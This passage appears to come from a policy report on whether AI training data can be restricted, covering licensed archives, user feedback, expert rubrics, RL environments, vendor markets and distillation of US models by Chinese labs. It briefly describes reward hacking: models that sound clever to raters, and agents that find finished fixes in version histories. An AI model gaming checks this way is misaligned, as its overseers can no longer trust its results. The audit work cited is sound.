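| AP to Anthropic | Election polling data | Undisclosed | OpenAI and Google, for other AP material |
| Spirit Airlines to Google | Emails, chats, code and operating records | $10 million, paid once | None reported |
| Closing start-ups, through SimpleClosure | Code, messages and documents | Typically $10,000 to $100,000 | Terms vary |

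These prices reflect what buyers expect from the data and don't measure the data's effect on a model. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has published a test comparing real workplace records with the alternatives. Volume is also a poor guide to value. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents, told the magazine that varied, detailed chats from one company can be worth more than a much fuller set of records from another.

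Blocking a single sale would probably do little. For the price of Spirit's archive, Google could have bought a hundred start-up archives at $100,000 each. Those archives would contain less about running a large company, but plenty of ordinary office work. A restriction would have to cover all such sales, including those by companies with only weeks to raise cash before they close.

### Data that a product generates

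Some companies collect valuable data when people use their products. A code assistant suggests a few lines, and the programmer accepts, edits or deletes them. The company records the choice and trains the next version to make more suggestions like the ones people kept. A better assistant may attract more users, who generate more records. Carmakers can also learn from when drivers take over from an automated system, and search engines can learn from the results people click.

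GitHub, which hosts code, changed its terms in March 2026 to let it train on how individual customers use its Copilot assistant, unless they opt out. It says it doesn't train on private code merely stored on its servers. OpenAI has people read some ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026).

A company that runs a service can also stop others from using data its customers wrote. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack, which Salesforce owns, stopped other software firms from searching or storing messages, even with the customer's permission. A rival can still buy the exported archive of a company that has closed, but it can't easily get ongoing conversations.

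In September 2025 Cursor, which makes code-writing software, reported that a model trained on feedback from users made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them 28% more often. Robots can also generate feedback. Two months later the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that training on its robots' own attempts, with human corrections, more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. These results show that feedback helps, but not how much of it a company needs.

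Search engines offer better evidence on that point. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much data from past searches it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The remaining gap came from rare searches, for which the small engine had few examples. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found a similar levelling off in the accuracy of Amazon's sales forecasts. A longer sales history for a product improved forecasts by less and less, and adding more products barely helped.

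More users therefore help mostly with unusual cases, and an incumbent can have far more users than its competitors. In the US antitrust case against Google, the judge found in 2024 that Google gathers as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years. Private data of this kind is easy to withhold unless a court orders a company to share it. In 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors.

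Chatbots may depend less on data from their users than search engines do. DeepSeek had few chatbot users before January 2025, when it released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one. In mathematics and coding, software can provide feedback by checking a model's answers.

### BloombergGPT and a hospital model

BloombergGPT was an early test of whether a company's private archive could give it a lasting lead. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg described the model in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training data, some 363 billion tokens, was financial text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tests.

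Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a series of questions about company reports that required arithmetic, BloombergGPT got 43% right and GPT-4 got 76%, without any special financial training that OpenAI had disclosed. GPT-4 was also better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative, while BloombergGPT kept a small lead in picking out the names of people and organisations. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg's paper appeared, so BloombergGPT had already lost its lead on most of these public tests when the paper came out.

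The comparison is limited evidence against the value of private data, because OpenAI almost certainly used far more compute and most of Bloomberg's financial text came from the web. Bloomberg's own writing made up about 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training set. The case mainly shows that a specialised collection of largely public text does little to stop a stronger general model from outperforming a model trained on it.

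Hospital notes hardly ever reach the web. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 80 billion tokens of clinical text from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, mixed with a larger amount of web text. They tested hospital and general models on practical predictions, such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. General models did poorly on four of the five tasks when they had no examples from the hospital to learn from. After the researchers gave both kinds of model extra training on such examples, a hospital model with 1 billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times larger.

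Here the private records mattered in both pretraining and the extra training. It is harder to judge how long the lead will last, since other large hospital systems hold similar notes and could train their own models on them or sell a rival access to them. The tasks also concern running hospitals, and a developer without these notes could still build a model with broad medical knowledge from textbooks and journals.

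### Access without a copy

Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, argue that developers have used very little of the world's data. They estimate that the training sets of leading models contain a few hundred terabytes at most, while all digitised data amounts to about 180 zettabytes, around a billion times more. Hospitals, banks, factories and government offices hold much of that data.

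Measuring in bytes exaggerates the gap. An hour of video can take up a gigabyte, while a transcript of its speech takes about 50 kilobytes, some 20,000 times less. A large part of the total must also be duplicates, recordings and machine logs that would be of little use for training a language model. But even a tiny useful fraction would be large compared with the public web.

Trask and Strahm attribute the shortage to the way data is sold. An owner who sells a copy loses control of it and creates a competitor, because the buyer can use or resell the same information. News Corp's two similar deals suggest that this problem is smaller for publishers, who keep producing new articles. It is much worse for a hospital with a fixed archive.

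Their remedy is "attribution-based control". An AI system would qualify if data owners could decide which of its answers their data supports, and users could decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. This could work as follows:

1. Each owner trains a separate part of the model on its own data, inside hardware that keeps the data encrypted to outsiders.
2. The system combines the parts, or looks up passages in the owners' databases, when a user asks a question.
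3. It records which sources contributed, and pays their owners.
4. An owner that wants to leave withdraws its part, and the rest of the model carries on without it.

Trask runs OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology of this kind, and Strahm leads its policy work. They want the US defence research agency DARPA to fund a first system, with grants for early users and common technical standards to follow.

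FlexOlmo, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, shows that steps 1, 2 and 4 can work at a modest scale. It combined a public model with modules trained separately on different datasets, and the combined model's average score was 41% higher than the public model's. Anyone running the combined model could switch a module off. However, the datasets were only stand-ins for private collections such as company or hospital files.

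Trask and Strahm are too optimistic about the overhead of their privacy tools, which they compare to that of an encrypted web page. The comparison may be fair for protected chips, but for large models, computing directly on encrypted data is still thousands of times slower than ordinary computing.

Who owns the trained module matters as much as where the data is stored. If the developer can take the module's parameters away, it keeps most of what it wanted from the data, and the data owner is little better off than if it had sold a copy of the data. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the module and use it to answer queries. Even then, a customer could collect the answers and train another model on them.

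Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would collect web text and human feedback and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. They reason that one person who withholds data has no bargaining power, because a few examples make no difference to a model. The trust would have trouble excluding anyone from web text already in circulation. Pooling works better for records that have never left their holders, such as hospital notes. If a country's hospitals offered access only through a common gatekeeper, the government could set the terms for every developer and end access later, as Ukraine can with its drone videos.

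### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Licensed archives | Internal company and medical records | Data from a company's own users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability lost | Little general ability, but some recent and specialist facts | Large for some hospital predictions; unmeasured for office work | Mostly quality on unusual cases |
| Existing copies | Many, including other licensees and old web crawls | Few until a sale or leak | Usually only the company that runs the service |
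| Cost of a substitute | Low for general news | Low for one start-up's files, high for a large hospital system's | High for a newcomer with few users, unless software can check the answers |
| Lasting value | Short for news, long for reference works | Probably years for medical records; unknown for office work | Needs renewal as products and users change |
| Detection and reversal | Contracts can allow audits, but the model keeps what it learned | A secret resale is hard to spot; controlled access can be cut off | Outsiders see little without a court order or a leak |

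## Human preferences, expert work and training environments

AI developers pay people to produce data that would not otherwise exist, such as ratings of a chatbot's answers, example solutions to professional problems, and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. At first, only the vendor that supplies the data and the developer that buys it have copies, so this data looks much easier to restrict than web pages.

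### How ratings train a model

The first version of ChatGPT learned from human ratings through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict people's choices.
3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

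In the second step, the usual formula turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In the third step, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

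reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the chatbot's word choices have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

A small amount of human work can change a model a great deal. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors for this work. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model had little if any more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was better at doing what people asked.

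Raters can also reward answers that only look right. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature carried by ifeng, describes chatbots that learned to sound clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because software can test whether code runs. Nobody had an objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write such tests.

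### Demonstrations and rubrics

Katya, a former journalist who appears in the feature under a pseudonym, joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours.

An ideal answer is a demonstration, which a model learns to imitate. A list of criteria is a rubric, which another model can use to grade any number of new attempts at the same question, whereas a person's rating covers only the two answers that person saw. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese data industry, some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, and a few need more than a hundred.

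### Inside a training environment

To show what an AI agent needs to practise office work, 硅星人Pro gives the example of a manager who writes to an assistant, "I want to see someone in Shanghai next week. Please arrange it." A training environment for this kind of work has three parts.

The software imitates an office with email, chat, a calendar and a booking system. It has to react to whatever the agent does, so an email the agent sends must change what the mailbox shows. It also has to reset after each attempt, and many copies may have to run at once without mixing their data.

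The task consists of the manager's message and the clues in the office, such as old emails showing whom the manager wants to see and a calendar with a conflict. One imitation office can support hundreds of tasks.

The automatic check scores how well the agent did. A program can compare the booking with the calendar. Checking only that an email went out would be a mistake, because the agent may have written to the wrong person. A model can use an expert's rubric to grade qualities such as whether the itinerary is convenient.

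The agent then tries the task many times. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the average (0.25) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). The passing attempts get +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58, and training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the scores can come from a learned reward model or from fixed rules.

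A training task is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Barber and Denain consulted 18 practitioners for Epoch AI. Several wanted a model to pass a task in at least 2% or 3% of attempts before training on it, and one suggested dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches around 70%. As the model improves, its developer has to order harder tasks.

### Prices and quality

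A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Better copies of complicated products cost far more. The widely repeated price of $300,000 for a clone of Slack comes from one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Several other interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, so 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost as much as the clone.

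Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, which proposes banning such sales to Chinese developers, takes the premium as a sign of how valuable it is to have data that others lack. But a vendor with only a handful of possible customers also has to charge several times more for exclusive rights to make up for lost sales. Some buyers will pay the premium, but its size doesn't measure how much exclusivity improves their models.

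There are plenty of poor environments, but one founder called "maintaining quality while scaling" the number one bottleneck, and Barber and Denain agree. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managers have to stop them from using chatbots to do the work, and engineers have to close loopholes in the checks. For example, an agent that is supposed to fix a bug may look up the finished fix in the project's later history. Auriel Wright, a former Google researcher, warns vendors that broken environments make models worse. Some of the people interviewed sell environments and have an interest in calling them hard to make, but buyers made the same complaints.

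Faulty tasks also waste computing power. Mechanize, one of the vendors, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, more than most tasks cost to buy. A developer short of chips therefore has even more reason to pay for tasks that work.

### The American vendors

The best-known vendors are Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Handshake, all American. Dagher writes that four US companies hold more than 75% of the market "by one industry count", but doesn't identify the count or the companies. Private companies publish few accounts, and estimates of their size vary widely. *Feeding the machine* cites reported 2024 revenue of $870 million for Scale AI, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

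Surge's chief executive told Forbes that the company's revenue was about $1.2 billion that year. Mercor has the best-documented recent figures, from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of that came from developers of general AI models. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

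Developers seem able to do without any single vendor, although Dagher argues that they can't easily leave vendors with so much accumulated know-how. After Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 and hired some of its staff, several rival developers mostly stopped buying from the company. Other vendors took over the work, although most of these were also American. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups that now sell environments.

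### What Chinese developers buy

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The $500 million covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for training environments, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out.

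Few published sales figures support the total. The start-up AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese customers. Even at its June revenue rate of $2 billion a year, that share would be $40 million a year. If the total is right, other vendors must account for more than $400 million of it.

Chinese estimates are also lower. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's core budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million). Both figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling, or if the Chinese estimate leaves out foreign purchases. Either way, American developers spend much more. Hovde's *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year.

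There is even less evidence on what the purchases achieve. Kourabi and Patel wrote that they believed Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving two of those companies' models. They published no test of this. In September 2026, Mercor published a test in which it trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 expert-written tasks. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is a substantial gain on professional work, but Mercor was testing its own product, and it is unclear how well the model would have done if trained on free tasks instead.

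Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that rapidly improving the quality of RL environments is unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend. That argument concerns developers that already have environments, so a developer cut off from them could still fall behind.

### Replacing the human

Rating is the easiest human work to replace. With AI feedback, a model reads two answers and picks the better one according to written instructions, and the rest of the training stays the same. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback on summaries. People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. AI feedback works when the judging model can recognise a good answer, but a model that can't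 find the flaw in a contract can't reliably reward another model for avoiding it.

A program can replace the judge when a task has a definite answer. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it built from a pretrained model without the usual worked examples. The model practised on problems, mostly in mathematics and coding, and earned rewards for correct results and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training its successor, R1, with thousands of worked examples.

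Developers can also build coding tasks from public software. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass, among other conditions, which left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Tests don't measure everything programmers value, since a poorly designed solution can still pass.

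*LIMA* (2023) suggested that developers might need very few examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no ratings. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn the style of an assistant. The result still holds up fairly well for tone and format, but it offers little help with long tasks, where an agent has to recover from its own mistakes.

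| Task | Substitute for paid human data | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone, format and simple summaries | AI feedback or a small curated set | The model picks up the judge's biases |
| Competition mathematics and short programs | Rewards that a program can check | Explanations may be hard to read |
| Bugs in large software projects | Tasks built from public code | Tests miss poor design |
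| Forms, bookings and spreadsheets | Checks on the final result | Someone still has to build realistic software |
| Legal advice, financial analysis and advertising | AI grading against a rubric | Experts still have to write good rubrics |

The vendors are automating some of their work. Dagher reports that Mercor now spends more on running AI models than on its own employees. Start-ups are also trying to have models write rubrics, but people still wrote most of them in early 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel.

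### China's own vendors

For professional work, a Chinese developer's best substitute may be a domestic vendor. 硅星人Pro reports that the boom in such companies reached China six to twelve months after it began in Silicon Valley. Nobody has measured the gap in quality, though some people treat this delay as a measure of it. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly raising money in September at a $2.5 billion valuation.

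The supply of experts is growing too. Platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) per task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June the Chinese government called for industry experts to take a larger part in this work. Chinese developers can also turn to Appen, an Australian company that Palazzolo describes as increasingly serving them.

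Data quality is a serious problem. Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan for each, but subcontractors took most of the money, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Buyers usually inspected 3% to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors did the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts. Large buyers have responded by running ablations on each vendor's data and blacklisting the worst vendors.

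Training environments also have faults. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi leaked information through their version histories. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit such environments, so they have a reason to stress the problem. American data has similar faults. OpenAI stopped using a well-known coding test after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 questions it checked.

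*Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Lambert, May 2026) described Chinese developers as building their own practice data instead of buying it. By November, 硅星人Pro found that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were buying more from outside vendors. One Chinese training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples could make a model quite capable in a specialised field. Records of how people use software reportedly cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, so 10,000 would cost about $1.5 million to $4.4 million. A large developer can easily afford that, so its main difficulty is finding a vendor whose examples are all as good as the vendor's sample.

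### The breach at Mercor

On 30 March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data allegedly included source code, interviews with experts and other company secrets, and that the asking price for a non-exclusive copy was $1 million. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and had not resumed it by July.

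It isn't publicly known how much training data the thieves took, or whether any developer bought it. Still, the breach shows that exclusive contracts offer limited protection when one vendor stores material for several competing developers. A ban on sales would do nothing about stolen files, and could make them more attractive to a developer that can no longer buy data openly.

Old training data can also be worth more to a developer that is catching up than to the original buyer, because tasks that have become too easy for a leading model may be at the right level for one that is a year behind.

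### Answers to the five questions

1. **Capability lost.** Little in conversation, mathematics or short programs. The loss could be large in long professional tasks, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the data.
2. **Existing copies.** Usually only the vendor and one or more customers, plus whoever holds the files stolen from Mercor.
3. **Cost of a substitute.** Low if a program can check the answer. Expert work may cost a few million dollars per field in China, plus the time needed to build reliable quality control.
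4. **Lasting value.** A leading developer needs harder tasks as its model improves, so a cut-off would affect it quickly. A follower can keep using older tasks for longer.
5. **Detection and reversal.** Vendors have few large customers, which makes their sales easier to audit. Contractors are less useful as witnesses, because many, like Katya, never learn who the client is. Undoing a breach is relatively cheap, because developers use most of this data in post-training.

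## Training on another model's outputs

A developer can train on a stronger model's answers instead of paying experts to write them. Anyone with an account can buy these answers by the token, so the model's maker has to try to keep competitors from training on the same answers it sells to millions of customers.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) for training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more. A common form of the loss at each point is

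loss = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the loss is 0.085. Training then adjusts all three of the student's probabilities at once.

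An outsider can't do this with Claude or ChatGPT, because their makers don't give customers the full list of probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The outsider can only collect the teacher's text and fine-tune the student on it, which means training it further to predict that text:

loss = −ln q(y)

Here y is the token the teacher generated. If the teacher generated the first word in the example, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's output, this loss equals the first one plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Both methods therefore train the student towards the same target, but the outsider needs more text, because each token is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities.

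A developer that distils its own models, as DeepSeek did for V4, can use either method. So can anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher.

### What a student gains

DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples it had assembled, roughly 600,000 of which included worked reasoning. The table shows four of these models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen, with scores from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

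| Model | 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) | Graduate-level science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 in the mathematics competition, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is effective and uses few resources, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

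Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues needed far fewer examples in *s1* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score in the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and to 56.7 when they made the model reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at the rental price assumed for Olmo 3. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave a score of 53.3, so choosing examples carefully mattered more than using many.

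The competition has only 30 questions, so the full gain is nine more correct answers. The student's pretraining data also included a lot of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples probably did more to improve its use of that knowledge than to add to it. A weak model would gain less from so few examples.

The main new evidence from 2026 comes from companies that want to stop others from distilling their models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, did better than those trained on summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation produced significant gains in the company's own research, with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected.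 Students also gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no scores, so these gains are hard to compare with those in the 2025 experiments.

### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the accounts disguised where the requests came from. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and using software tools. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

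Buying this many answers is cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens and cost about $480,000 at $15 per million output tokens. The same money would buy 480 expert-written training tasks at $1,000 each. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the cost to $2.4–6 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of input text, which can be high when an agent works through a large codebase.

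Anthropic published much larger counts in September. The costs below use the same assumption of 2,000 tokens, or three cents per exchange.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Output cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | $4,500 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | $100,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | $390,000 |
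| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | $4.5 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | $690,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $360,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | $100,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | $12,000 |

Some exchanges did not become training examples. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build training infrastructure. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, cautions that Anthropic's earlier counts were allegations that nobody had independently verified.

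On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

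Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions of R1 and V3. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b for Moonshot, although OpenAI released that model for anyone to download and use.

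### The argument over Kimi K3

The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. SCSP puts it at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory repeated the accusation.

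Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But Fable 5 had first launched by 11 June, when Willison (2026) wrote about its safeguards. Given this timing, Fable's answers are very unlikely to have shaped K3's pretraining, though Moonshot could still have used some in post-training.

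Anthropic's September report gives limited support to the accusation about Fable. It describes the campaigns since February as targeting Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus. K3 may therefore have gained more from Opus's outputs than from Fable's, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much it gained from either.

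China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in the 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The company wrote that it had not deliberately added synthetic data when pretraining the base model, but that some web pages it used contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

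Several American specialists also think that officials overstate the effect. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but thought the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. He pointed out that training on a strong model's text sometimes makes the model being trained worse, as happened with Olmo 3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own advances in reinforcement learning, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

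Just Security published the opposite reading, that the disclosures show China's apparent efficiency did not rest on engineering alone. The two readings can both be true, because a company can have excellent engineers and still save months by training on another model's outputs.

Lambert's best technical argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model has to practise on its own attempts. A rival's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts uses most of the compute. But a strong model can still write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader, and in September that Zhipu had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. Part of Lambert's case is also out of date, since DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times the total he had dismissed in February.

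The official disclosures count exchanges and accounts but don't measure how much distillation improved any Chinese model. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to that improvement. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen 3, but s1 showed that even 1,000 well-chosen examples can matter. Moonshot could test the effect directly by training K3 again without the American models' answers. An outside laboratory could get a rougher estimate by fine-tuning an open-weight model on a similar number of Claude exchanges and comparing it with the same model trained on answers from open-weight teachers.

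### Synthetic data without a rival's help

A developer cut off from Claude can make synthetic data with a model it already has. A common method is to have the model try a problem several times, keep the correct solutions and train on them. A model that solves a difficult problem in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, so it can often produce training data for problems it usually gets wrong. DeepSeek produced most of the reasoning examples for R1 in roughly this way. Without a reliable way to check the solutions, the model may train on its own mistakes.

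Developers can also generate training data with other developers' open-weight models, as the Olmo 3 team did. Lambert reports that the team used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. He describes buying answers from a company's model as a shortcut to more compute, especially for Chinese developers that have money but can't get enough chips. Cutting off that access therefore hurts developers most when they are also short of chips.

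Even if every American company closed its models to Chinese developers, those developers could still distil Kimi K3, and their models would gain any skills K3 had learned from American models.

### Model collapse

Some people hope that training on synthetic data will be self-limiting, because models trained on other models' text eventually deteriorate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on it, and repeated the process. Each generation predicted real text less well than the one before. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

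Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, and a model learns this rate perfectly and then writes 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case a successor trained only on those documents can't learn about it.

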